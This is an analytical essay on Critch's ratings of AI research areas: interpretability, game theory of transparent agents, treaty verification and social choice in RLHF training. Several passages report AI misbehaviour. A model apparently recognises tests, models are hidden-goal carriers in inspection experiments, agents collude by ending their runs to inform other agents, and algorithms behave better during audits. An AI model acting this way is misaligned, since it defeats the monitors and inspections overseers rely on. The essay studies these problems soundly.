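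Critch thought there was a more than 1% chance that all of AI research would make this move if about 100 more researchers made that their goal. Even a small chance could justify the effort. If AI has 50,000 researchers and the 100 raise the probability of a complete shift by one percentage point, they would bring in 500 people on average, or five each. But Critch estimated only the chance of a shift if the 100 tried, not the chance if they didn't, so their contribution could be smaller. He thought the move could take 20 to 30 years and that commercial incentives might eventually support it.

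This ambition explains the higher of Critch's two sets of neglect scores, while the lower set is for people who want to join a small field early. Both sets are based on the number of researchers, although he defined neglect in the rest of the table as a shortage of technical progress.

Critch's main reservation was that the field's research can also help machines deceive people, which could weaken norms of honesty throughout society. He had seen projects that aimed at such deception, but he recommended the field anyway because he thought readers of his post were unlikely to join them. But his reason doesn't rule out other people misusing honest research. A study of which gestures make people trust a robot, meant to help robots signal their intentions clearly, could also help a company build one that hides them. Elsewhere in the table, Critch lowered scores for this kind of misuse.

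The argument from habits needs evidence for two claims. One is that working with people makes researchers more attentive to human vulnerability. Comparing researchers in different fields can't establish this, because people who already care about users may be more likely to choose human-robot interaction. Following researchers before and after they change fields would be more informative. Better still, a university could randomly assign students to projects with or without human participants. A year later, it could ask them all to review the same product design and count the harms each student notices.

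Critch cited no studies of this kind and relied on his own impression of the field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* offers some indirect evidence from neighbouring fields. Among papers that try to bridge AI safety and AI ethics, 13 of the 38 from AI safety discussed the knowledge and authority that public oversight requires, compared with 1 of the 21 from AI ethics. The fields differ in what their members write about, but these counts don't show whether a field changed its members' interests or attracted people who already had them.

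The other claim is that attention to people reduces existential risk. The person in a robotics laboratory is usually the robot's user, but Critch expected the worst harms to fall on outsiders. A researcher could become very good at detecting a passenger's unease in a self-driving car and never consider how a million such cars would affect a city. Critch also applied his argument to fairness research, where it is easier to accept because that field deals with whole groups.

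Critch gave human-robot interaction an educational value of 7 for a separate reason. A robot can move in more ways than the person beside it can consciously track. He expected humanity to be in the same position with AI as a whole, unable to follow everything its machines were doing. Researchers who learn how one person can stay safe beside such a robot are at least working on a small version of that problem.

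## Interpretability, rated 8

Interpretability research tries to let people read machines' reasoning, which would make them safer around machines they can't fully follow. Critch gave no area a higher score for helpfulness.

### Transparent, explainable and interpretable

Critch separated three words that many researchers use interchangeably:

- A system is *transparent* if its users or developers can easily observe and track the important parts of its internal state.
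- It is *explainable* if someone can produce a useful explanation of its reasoning afterwards.
- It is *interpretable* if its reasoning has a structure that people can explain accurately without further engineering work.

Suppose a bank uses a points card to decide on loans. An applicant gets 3 points for missing a payment in the past year, 2 for owing more than 40% of her income and 1 for having just changed jobs, and the bank refuses anyone with 5 or more. The card is interpretable because the sum is the reason for the refusal. If the bank uses a neural network instead, its engineers can print every number in the network and still not know why it refused an applicant. They might add a second program that gives her low income as the main reason. But this explanation could be wrong, because the network may have relied on her postcode, which is often correlated with income.

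Critch took this narrow sense of "interpretable" from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that developers should build interpretable models from the start. She thought that explaining "black boxes", meaning models whose workings people can't follow, would probably perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm to society. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she also proposed that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without first proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate, a test most black boxes would probably fail.

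A parliament is more likely to adopt Rudin's rule if research shows that interpretable models perform nearly as well as black boxes. Critch gave interpretability an educational value of 6 because some results in the field had shown, to his mild surprise, that developers could keep a system interpretable without losing much performance. Such results change how much legibility society can reasonably expect from institutions that rely on AI.

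Much of the research now called interpretability starts with an already trained neural network. Researchers look for patterns in its internal numbers that accompany a concept, such as a false statement, then alter those patterns and check whether the network's behaviour changes as they expect. This work examines the network's actual calculations, so it is less likely than the bank's second program to produce a plausible but false reason. By Critch's definitions, though, it makes systems explainable rather than interpretable, because every explanation takes a lot of extra engineering.

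Critch gave the 8 to the area as a whole, and his seven example papers cover both building interpretable models and analysing trained ones. Rudin co-wrote four of them, including one that predicts strokes from a set of rules. Only one of the seven, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* by Chris Olah and colleagues, is clearly about analysing trained neural networks. Readers who apply the 8 to current work on large language models are therefore using a score given to a rather different mixture of research. Nobody knows how to make a leading language model as easy to follow as a points card, so analysis after training is the main option for these systems.

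### What legible systems could change

Critch expected progress in interpretability to help in three ways, one of which was to make developers less likely to misjudge their own systems. This benefit matters more as systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra show more signs of recognising tests. Developers who suspect that a system behaves well only in tests need evidence beyond test results, and the system's internal calculations might provide it.

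Interpretability would also make it easier to hold systems and their designers accountable for the principles the systems embody, perhaps before those principles do serious harm. If a bank scores loan applicants with a points card that a regulator can read, she can object to a rule when the bank proposes it. If the bank uses a black box, she may have to wait until it has refused enough people to reveal a pattern, which no regulator could do if the harm were extinction.

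This benefit depends on outsiders getting access. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, which found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and didn't show them to users. Koen Holtman thought regulators could do much of this oversight through ordinary audits.

Critch thought the most important use of interpretability might be helping competing institutions and nations cooperate. He worried that institutions using a lot of AI would become opaque to one another, making it harder for them to cooperate or govern their systems jointly. If they could inspect each other's AI, they might agree to treaties they would otherwise be afraid to sign.

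### How good an inspection has to be

Suppose two countries promise not to program their AI-run satellites to jam each other's signals. If both keep the promise, each gets 3 points, and if both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. Without inspections, each country does better by breaking the promise whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1 point each instead of 3.

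Now suppose that each country inspects the other's system before the satellites go into service, and switches to jamming if it finds that the other has. A country that breaks the promise is caught with probability *p*, so it gets 1 point with probability *p* and 5 points otherwise. Its average is 5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p*. Keeping the promise yields 3, so it is at least as good as breaking it if inspections catch at least half of all violations (*p* ≥ 1/2).

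This calculation assumes that the other country will certainly keep its promise unless it finds a violation, and that inspectors never accuse an honest country. To relax these assumptions, let *β* be the probability that the other country keeps its promise when its inspectors find nothing, and let *q* be the probability of a false alarm. Keeping the promise then yields 3*β*(1 − *q*) on average, while breaking it yields 1 + 4*β*(1 − *p*). Keeping it is at least as good if *p* ≥ (1 + *β* + 3*βq*)/(4*β*). The table shows the required detection rate.

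| Chance the other country keeps its promise if it finds nothing | No false alarms | 10% false alarms | 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| 80% | 56% | 64% | 71% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 90% |

If a country thinks the chance is below one in three, keeping the promise isn't worthwhile even with perfect detection. Inspection can therefore support an agreement only between countries that already have some trust in each other. Each additional percentage point in the false alarm rate must be offset by three quarters of a point in the detection rate.

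### Players who can partly read each other

*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014), one of the papers Critch cited for his claim about cooperation, contains a general version of this argument. In its dilemma, a player can give up *c* to provide the other with a larger benefit *b*. The player intends to cooperate but considers switching to defection. She believes that the other would detect the switch with probability *α* and respond by defecting. If the other detects no switch, she expects the other to cooperate with probability *β*.

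They prove that cooperating is rational for her if and only if *αβb* ≥ *c*. Defecting saves her the cost but lowers her chance of receiving the benefit by *αβ*. If cooperation costs 1 and provides a benefit of 4, and she thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.8, she should cooperate if she thinks the chance of detection is at least 31.25%.

Capraro and Halpern wanted to explain why people often cooperate with strangers in one-off experiments. They suggested that people learn in everyday life that others can partly read their intentions, and carry this belief into the laboratory, where it is arguably wrong. The theorem therefore concerns what players believe about detection, not how well anyone can detect a switch. A treaty might fail because governments distrust an inspection method that works, or survive on a faulty method until one government learns how to fool it.

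Detection must also come early enough to affect the other player's choice. Capraro and Halpern cite an experiment by Shafir and Tversky in which 63% of people defected when they didn't know what the other player had done, but 90% defected when they knew. A player who already knows the other's choice can't influence it by being readable. In the satellite example, an inspection wouldn't help the agreement if both countries had already launched systems they couldn't change.

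The results for larger groups are especially relevant to multipolar risk. Suppose each member of a group can put a dollar into a common pool, and every dollar returns 60 cents to each member. In a group of two, *αβ* must be at least 2/3 for contributing to be rational. In a group of five, 1/6 is enough, because a member caught not contributing risks losing the contributions of four others.

Price competition works the other way. The cheapest seller takes the whole market, so keeping prices high eventually becomes irrational as the number of sellers grows. An agreement on AI could resemble either case. More members could make it stronger if each country's restraint makes every country a little safer, but would probably make it weaker if one cheat could gain a decisive lead over all the others.

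### Programs that prove things about each other

Critch also cited his own theorem, which he published in 2019 after releasing it in a 2016 preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. In the preprint, programs read each other's full source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma once. A program called FairBot searches for a proof, up to *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't.

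When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them either predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic: a proof system that can prove "if statement P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that, if P has a short enough proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can establish this from the code, so it can also prove P. Critch proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, so a program on a real computer could in principle complete the search.

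Earlier programs of this kind cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to one copy's code would make the copies defect. Critch proved that two differently written programs will cooperate if each is designed to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will, and if both can search through long enough proofs. FairBot is safe from exploitation if its proof system proves only true statements, because it cooperates only when it has proof that its opponent will too.

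Cooperation depends heavily on how the programs use what they read. A program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against its own copy, though it sounds friendlier than FairBot. If P is now "this program defects against its copy", the same argument shows that P has a proof, which both copies find.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that mutual defection also remains a stable outcome under full transparency, so transparency makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If both players submit programs that ignore the other's code and always defect, neither can do better by changing only its own program.

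### From short programs to large models

Critch's theorem requires each program to have the other's complete source code and to find a proof about it. The owner of a large AI model could hand over its billions of numbers, but nobody could read a strategy from them. A blind search for proofs would also be hopeless, because an alphabet of 30 symbols allows more than 10^147 strings of only 100 characters, and the theorem requires the search limit to grow with the length of the opponent's code. The theorem shows that legibility can change what rational players do, but it doesn't provide a method for inspecting large models.

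Capraro and Halpern's result is easier to apply because it requires only a probability of detection, but that probability is hard to estimate. A laboratory could train some models to hide a forbidden goal and count how many its inspectors catch. A rival government, though, would choose its own way of hiding the goal and test it against any inspection methods it knew about, so inspectors who catch 90% of the planted examples could catch far fewer in practice.

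Duclaux and colleagues studied partial transparency by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be. In prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency increased the amount of cooperation possible in stable outcomes. It also increased the amount that emerged as more successful programs became more common.

They presented this as a warning, because cooperation in their model represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another. They noted that in the Hugging Face incident some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. Critch's argument needs people and institutions to be able to see into AI systems, which is different from AI systems seeing into each other. Developers may be able to give people and institutions this access while restricting it for AI systems, but this would be difficult if rival governments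 used AI systems as inspectors.

Understanding how a rival will act can also make threats easier. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises research on agents that can simulate one another at a cost. Simulation can lead them to cooperate when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also leave them worse off by enabling new threats. If one country discovers that its rival's defence system always backs down when attacked, it has a new reason to threaten an attack. Critch doesn't consider this possibility in his discussion of interpretability.

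An approach closer to Rudin's would be to have a large model write a short program that acts in its place, since people could read the program even if they couldn't interpret the model. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines language models that write such programs and read their opponents' programs before play. The best models scored over 85% on a test of reasoning about such code. The approach suits a negotiation with a few fixed options better than an open-ended task, which would be hard to reduce to a short program.

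Applying the theory to human institutions requires further work. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), Critch and his colleagues only conjectured that their results about programs might have a simpler form that would suit institutions.

### Checking an agreement between countries

Any of these approaches would fail if a country showed inspectors one system and used another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, concentrate on this problem. They propose six largely independent ways to check how countries use thousands of AI chips over several months:

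- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

None of these six requires anyone to understand a model's internal calculations. They establish which models, data and code a country has used, so that inspectors can test them. The methods that rely on staff could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect countries could evade the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise found that many ideal technical solutions weren't yet feasible, but physical inspections of data centres could often substitute for them.

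Countries could therefore limit the size of AI projects, or require certain tests before release, without being able to interpret each other's models. This makes Critch's most important use of interpretability less essential than he suggested. But Baker and colleagues also warn that a model can comply with a technical rule, such as a maximum score on a test of dangerous capabilities, without being safe. To enforce a treaty against systems that intend to deceive or attack, inspectors would have to judge what a model would do outside the test, and interpretability could help.

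Confidentiality is another obstacle. In Critch's theorem the players exchange source code, but a country that shared a leading model this way would be giving it to a rival. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspections to protect models, data and code from theft. An interpretability tool for treaties would probably have to run on computers that both sides trust and report only whether the model complies.

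### Why faster development didn't lower the score

Critch expected companies to improve interpretability to speed up their own work, and thought it would become a crucial bottleneck for many of them. He rated interpretability 8 even though he had used a similar forecast against preference learning, which he rated 1. He had argued there that faster deployment leaves less time for treaties.

The difference is partly consistent with his own threshold model of release. Suppose again that a system's reliability after *t* years is 60 + 10*t* points and that the company requires 90. If the company's tests overstate reliability by 5 points, it will release the system after 2.5 years, when the true figure is 85. If better inspection corrects the error, the company will wait until year 3.

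Inspection may also help engineers find faults sooner. If reliability then rises by 15 points a year, the company can release the system in year 2, half a year earlier than without inspection, and with a true reliability of 90 instead of 85. Under the same model, an advance in robustness changes only the release date. Interpretability can therefore speed up deployment and still make the released system safer, because the company knows more about what it is releasing.

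Inspection also helps outsiders more than better training does, because a reliable inspection would let a regulator or rival government check a company's claim that it had trained a particular system well. Nisan and Rohin Shah had argued that alignment and preference learning could help regulators too, by showing that companies can build better-behaved systems, but without inspection regulators would still have to trust the company's claim about a particular system.

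Critch's other reason was that he thought interpretability was fairly neglected in 2020 relative to its value. He was rating further contributions as of that year, so he could expect an additional researcher to make more difference there than in preference learning. This is a good reason to choose the field, but the neglect score already reflects some of it.

These reasons justify a higher score for interpretability. A gap of seven points is harder to defend, because it depends on outsiders getting access and on inspection working even when developers have something to hide. Critch called the field a "pretty robustly safe and valuable career move" for new researchers, but he acknowledged part of this risk, saying he might become less enthusiastic if all the work served commercial or military goals instead of civic ones. The table gives neglect scores for three dates but only one helpfulness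 score, so it cannot show a change in his assessment.

### The forecast for 2030

Critch expected the neglect score for interpretability to fall from 8 in 2015 to 2 in 2030, the largest drop in the table. He thought companies would close most of the gap because they would need to understand their systems to improve them.

Evidence from OpenAI in 2026 shows that commercial incentives don't always have this effect. Developers can monitor a language model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This is the closest a large model comes to interpretability in Rudin's sense, because people can read the text without further engineering, but it helps only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra even though its own tests had shown problems with monitoring them this way. A company may want to understand its products and still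 accept less legibility in exchange for other improvements.

A neglect score of 2 would mean that technical progress had nearly caught up with the need. That is plausible by 2030 if engineers only need tools to find faults in their own systems. The need is much greater if it includes checking a rival's model for a treaty, because inspectors would have to know their detection and false-alarm rates against someone trying to deceive them. Baker and colleagues designed their six methods without relying on that ability. Critch thought treaty verification might be the most important use, and his forecast looks too optimistic for it.

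## Computational social choice, rated 7

Countries that could inspect each other's AI systems would still have to agree on what those systems should do. Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' separate preferences into one decision, and computational social choice develops algorithms for doing so. The papers Critch listed as good examples cover topics such as electing committees that represent minorities and making votes harder to manipulate. He also included mechanism design, which is the design of rules under which people who pursue their own interests produce a good result together.

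### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose that three equally large groups live along a river and rank three plans for sharing its water.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | A | B | C |
| Miners | B | C | A |
| Fishermen | C | A | B |

Farmers and fishermen prefer plan A to plan B, farmers and miners prefer B to C, and miners and fishermen prefer C to A. Every plan therefore loses to another by two to one, although each person's ranking is consistent.

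An AI system told to do "what society wants" has no good answer here, because whichever plan it picks, two thirds of the people would prefer a particular other plan. The system already has everyone's full ranking, so more data wouldn't help. Its designers have to give it a rule for choosing, and reasonable rules can lead to different plans.

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters. Four of them rank the options A-B-C, four A-C-B, nine B-C-A, four C-A-B and two C-B-A. Three well-known rules produce three different winners:

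- The Borda count gives an option 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time and, if the majorities form a cycle, ignores the narrowest one. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three and C beats A by seven. Without A's narrow win over B, the order is B, C, A.

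The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, a rule for combining people's rankings can meet three conditions only if it makes one person a dictator. The rule must always produce a consistent ranking, put one option above another whenever everybody does, and rank any two options only by how people compare those two. Most later researchers have given up the last condition, as Conitzer and colleagues explain, and let the ranking of two options depend partly on a third.

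Almost everyone would rank human extinction last, so a cycle is unlikely over whether to avoid it. Cycles are more likely over how to avoid it, for instance when countries must decide which of them will give up a profitable but dangerous use of AI.

### The algorithmic social contract

Critch thought that research on group decisions would help people work out what he called an *algorithmic social contract*, a set of broadly agreeable principles that society expects algorithms to obey. He considered writing an article about this in 2018, but found that the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan had already made the case.

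In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) starts from the common idea of keeping a human "in the loop", as when a pilot monitors an autopilot. This works because the pilot and the passengers both want a safe landing. An algorithm that drives millions of cars, or filters the news for millions of readers, affects people whose interests conflict. Rahwan argues that society must then agree on how to trade some values against others, and on who receives the benefits and who bears the burdens.

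People already make such trade-offs when they set speed limits. A limit of zero would prevent all accidents but make cars useless, so regulators look for a balance that the public will accept. The balance is harder to find for self-driving cars because it depends on many small design choices and can shift as the software learns. A car might protect its passengers slightly better by putting pedestrians at slightly more risk, even if no one decided that it should.

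Rahwan called for tools to find out what people value, to negotiate between them, and to check that algorithms comply. He described computational social choice as one tool for the negotiation. Another is the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal that a self-driving car should do what rational people would choose if they didn't know whether they were the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben argued that they would make the worst outcome as mild as possible. The two tools can give different answers, because if most voters are car owners, a vote may favour passengers even when pedestrians have much more to lose.

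To find out what people value, Rahwan and his colleagues built a public survey about moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars, and collected more than 30 million decisions. However, the people who choose to take a survey may differ from those the cars will endanger. Somebody must also choose a rule for combining the answers.

To check compliance, Rahwan wanted auditors to test how algorithms behave, with help from other algorithms. A monitoring program could continuously measure the bias of a news filter and raise an alarm when the bias passed a set level. He warned that an algorithm might detect an audit and behave better during it, as some cars' software does in emissions tests, so he also recommended monitoring algorithms in real use.

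### A forecast in five steps

Critch thought existing methods were far from providing a complete algorithmic social contract. He explained why one would become necessary with a forecast in five steps:

1. Companies develop very powerful AI that they can align with individual users, and they sell it instead of keeping it for themselves.
2. The technology spreads widely, which he called the "alignment revolution".
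3. Society becomes much harder to understand, unless people work hard to keep its structure simple. They find it more difficult to follow international events or to make the economy serve their happiness and survival.
4. Events move too quickly for people to monitor, so they need algorithms to hold the combined behaviour of other algorithms to account.
5. Society therefore needs experts who can turn shared values into precise rules. Critch thought that few areas of computer science had much of this expertise, and that most of it was in and around computational social choice.

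He gave four reasons for the first step. Sales bring in money and information about users. A company that hoards such a technology looks antisocial. Selling it lets society learn what AI can do and adjust gradually, which is a moral argument against hoarding. Finally, political leaders will be happier if technical elites share what they have.

Critch was least committed to the claim about wide distribution. He said he might be wrong, and he welcomed research on how to align AI that only a few people control. He also considered an alternative to government by algorithm, in which people agree to slow or stop their use of the technology until their laws catch up. He doubted that existing legal norms were developed enough to keep such an economy stable, but he thought they were much better than the replacements many computer scientists naively propose.

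Each step depends on the ones before it. A reader who gives each of the first four an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, should give all four together only about a 41% chance. If any step failed, social choice research would be much less urgent than Critch thought, though it could still be useful, since a single AI system serving a whole country would also need a rule for combining its citizens' wishes.

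### The first two steps in 2026

By late 2026 companies were selling their leading systems widely, as Critch had expected, but were restricting the most dangerous functions. OpenAI, for example, put safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether.

Although the pressures to sell are evidently strong, Critch didn't account for the pressure to withhold some functions. He expected hoarding to look antisocial, but when a system can help someone attack computer networks, the public may instead think it antisocial for a company to sell every function.

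Critch's forecast also applied to systems that companies can align with their users, but OpenAI wrote in 2026 that it couldn't fully rely on alignment during its research. Companies have therefore begun to distribute powerful AI before reaching the point where Critch's first step begins. The events of 2026 are a weak test of what will happen after an alignment revolution, although they show that companies won't necessarily wait for one.

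If restrictions last, everyone may have a capable assistant while a few companies and governments control the most powerful functions. Fewer parties would then have to agree on rules for those functions, which might make ordinary treaties and licences more practical. But everyone else would have less power to enforce those rules.

### Why not let future AI work it out?

Critch called it "a terrible idea" to wait until AI is clever enough to solve these problems, because people who hand over the questions become less able to check whether the answers are reasonable.

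In the example with 23 voters, an AI system could recommend C and truthfully explain that C has the highest Borda score. Someone who had never studied voting might accept this as a mathematical fact about what the group wants, not knowing to ask why the system used the Borda count when two other respectable rules choose A and B. AI could help with parts of the work, such as finding proofs that people can check, but a proof can't establish which conditions a fair rule should meet.

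Seth Baum, who directs research at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, had a more basic objection. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers can't delegate these questions completely even if they want to. They have to decide three things before the system starts:

- *Standing*: whose values count?
- *Measurement*: how will the system find out what those values are?
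- *Aggregation*: how will it combine them?

Only a group's existing members can vote to change who belongs to it. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. An AI system asked to decide whose values should count will likewise start from its designers' instructions about whom to ask.

Baum used self-driving cars to show how much standing can matter. One study found that a car's energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on its programming. If cars learn how to drive from their occupants, they may go faster and pollute more, because the people who breathe the fumes have no say. Children are another difficult case, since around a quarter of all people are under 15 and elections exclude them. Future generations may vastly outnumber everyone alive, but they can't answer a survey.

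Social choice appeals to some designers because it seems to save them from imposing their own ethics on everyone else, but Baum replied that they still do so through these three decisions. Others favour it because crowds may be wise. Baum pointed out that this requires an independent standard for what makes a result better, which the crowd can't supply without circular reasoning. He concluded that the three decisions may matter more than whether to use social choice at all. A designer who programs in a fixed moral theory must also decide whether it covers future people.

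Critch recommended Baum's article as a warning against treating social choice as a complete solution. The warning is compatible with a high score, since a field can be valuable for identifying a decision that its methods can't settle. But Baum also observed that social choice theory has traditionally concentrated on aggregation, which is how people's views are combined. A score of 7 looks generous if the most harmful mistakes are about standing, which is whose views are counted, because more theorems about voting rules will do little to prevent those mistakes.

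*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) added that people could bias such a system by changing the society it learns from. In extreme cases, they might use fertility policy or genocide to change whose values are counted. A better voting rule would not prevent this, because it would still combine the values of whoever was left. Baum proposed using ethics to distinguish good influences on society's values from bad ones, and governance to act on the distinction. He also suggested that designers might want to use something other than social choice.

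### Can existing institutions cope?

Paul Christiano accepted that many important problems would remain after researchers learned to align AI with individual users, but he thought society had obvious ways to approach them. In the comments under Critch's post, he suggested that firms and governments could use the same alignment techniques as individuals, so people could keep forming organisations in the familiar way and give them AI. He also suggested that AI systems representing individual people could take part in markets and democracies.

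Christiano then questioned the third and fourth steps of the forecast. He argued that if society becomes too complicated to follow, people could build AI that represents their interests in understanding and changing it. He regarded this as a problem of aligning AI with its user, the kind of work Critch considered unhelpful. He also found it unclear what Critch expected to go wrong once existing institutions had AI and coordinated most of what it did. If people became smart enough to outgrow their legal system, he said, they could hopefully use their intelligence to improve it at the same pace.

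He thought that improving institutions directly, in anticipation of AI, was one of the most important ways to make the world better. He also thought that making AI relatively better at tasks that help guide society in a good direction was among the most important kinds of AI research apart from alignment. Neither seemed to him much like computational social choice, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people for the work. He was surprised that he and Critch had started from such similar concerns and reached such different conclusions.

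Critch agreed that Christiano had understood his view, and replied that giving everyone a faithful AI system is like "turning up the volume" on each person's agency. This doesn't automatically make society healthier, and it may hasten a destructive outcome. For example, if two neighbours are suing each other over a fence and both hire tireless AI lawyers who do exactly as they're told, the dispute may become larger and more expensive without becoming easier to settle.

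Critch thought that making the systems even more faithful to their users wouldn't help. He wanted developers to align them with the rest of society, meaning they should fit into it as well as serve it. A system therefore needs a suitable structure as well as a suitable goal. It should be transparent, and other people should be able to see that it is beneficial and fair. Otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whether it is fair, and he expected the resulting instability and competition to increase existential risk.

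Critch anticipated the reply that a perfectly aligned system would redesign itself to be transparent and fair, because its users would ultimately benefit. He preferred to build systems that way from the start rather than hope they would transform themselves. He thought this was necessary to reduce existential risk to a tolerable level, such as below 3% or 1%.

Sammy Martin sided with Critch. He thought it was premature to assume that a world with advanced AI would need only the reforms that good government needs anyway, since nobody had yet done the research that might show otherwise. He called solving alignment "plan A" and asked why people should put all their hope in it when "plan B" was relatively neglected. Christiano agreed that the assumption would be premature and said he wasn't arguing for relying on plan A alone. He asked why Critch thought plan B was so much more important even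 before considering how neglected it was.

Christiano's position leaves open whether institutions can improve as quickly as AI changes the world. A parliament may take years to pass a law, and giving every member an AI adviser speeds up the drafting more than the negotiation. He also assumed that an organisation can direct an AI system much as a person can. Organisations already have ways to settle on instructions, such as board votes, but these evolved for decisions made at human speed. If a company's AI makes thousands of important choices an hour, somebody has to decide in advance how it should weigh different shareholders' interests, which is a social choice problem.

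In his reply, Critch explained why AI systems should be transparent and visibly fair, but he didn't say what voting theory would contribute to either goal. Transparency is a goal of interpretability research and visible fairness is a goal of fairness research, so his reply supports the scores of 8 and 6 for those areas better than the 7 for social choice. He also didn't explain why a company would build systems that fit into society if its competitors sold ones that only served their users.

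Christiano raised a similar difficulty with Vanessa Kosoy, who had warned that a minority might gain absolute power through AI. He asked why a group with that much power would use methods designed to share it. Kosoy thought the safest design might be a system that combines everyone's input, and that politicians would have to require it by law. Christiano thought such a system was unlikely to replace the state and that replacing it would probably be undesirable. The exchange shows how much Critch's case depends on his theory of governance demands. Better algorithms for group decisions will help only if some institution is strong enough to insist on them and does so before power becomes too concentrated.

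### Training a chatbot is already a vote

Since 2020, researchers have found a more immediate use for social choice in training language models. Developers who use RLHF collect judgements from many people, who often disagree, and the usual method treats their disagreements as random errors about a single right answer.

Conitzer and colleagues proposed replacing this with an explicit decision procedure. Their paper, which came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, contains proposals but no experiments. In one proposal, a jury ranks several possible answers to each question, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the developers train the system on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate an answer, then simulates the ratings of a representative population, including people who were never asked.

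They also warned about strategic raters. Suppose three people rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, so the average is 5. The person who gave it a 3 can lower the average to 4 by claiming to rate it 0. If the developers use the median instead, the result is 6 either way.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers have since proved. One result is that standard RLHF already contains a voting rule. If developers had unlimited comparisons and could give every answer its own score, the learned rewards would rank the answers exactly as the Borda count does.

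If the 23 voters were rating three answers from a chatbot, and compared each pair equally often, the system would learn to rank C highest. Only six people put C first, but only four put it last, while eleven put A last and eight B. The Borda count rewards answers that most people find acceptable. This can be useful on a divisive subject, but critics say it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

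The method also has faults that few people would choose deliberately. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins 60% of their comparisons. Now the developers add a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 40% against A and 100% against the paraphrase. B's average is 70%, so it now gets the higher reward. Language models produce many near-identical answers, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers still have to define what counts as close.

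In another theorem, Ge and colleagues proved that a reward function can rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees about them. A real reward function can't score each answer independently, because it calculates scores from features that many answers share, so changing one score changes others. The function fits the comparisons that affect its overall error most, and these may not include the unanimous one. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how often they occur in commercial systems.

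### Lotteries and strong feelings

A simple comparison also doesn't show how much people care. If raters split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent, or they may be two camps with strong, opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but that two can under fairly mild assumptions. Developers could then choose to protect people who strongly object to an answer. This seems an easy improvement, since it requires only one more question per rater.

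Researchers have also found that choosing at random, with calculated probabilities, can deal with majorities that go in circles. A *maximal lottery* is a set of probabilities that no other choice can beat, on average, in a majority comparison. For the farmers, miners and fishermen, it gives each plan a one-third chance. For the 23 voters, the margins of one, three and seven votes lead to probabilities of 7/11 for B, 3/11 for A and only 1/11 for C, the answer that standard RLHF would reward most.

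*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to training. The system plays against versions of itself and wins a round when people would prefer its answer. Halpern and colleagues compare the methods by how many times more satisfied people could have been, on average, with the best possible answers in the worst case. When raters reliably choose the answer they like more, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as for Nash learning. No method that gets one comparison from each person can do much better than Nash learning. These guarantees cover the worst possible pattern of preferences, so the difference in ordinary use could be much smaller.

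A lottery suits a chatbot that answers the same question a million times, because each view then gets a share of the answers. It is less suitable for a decision society can make only once. If a third of people want to deploy a system that may be impossible to switch off, a one-in-three chance of deploying it isn't a compromise the others could accept.

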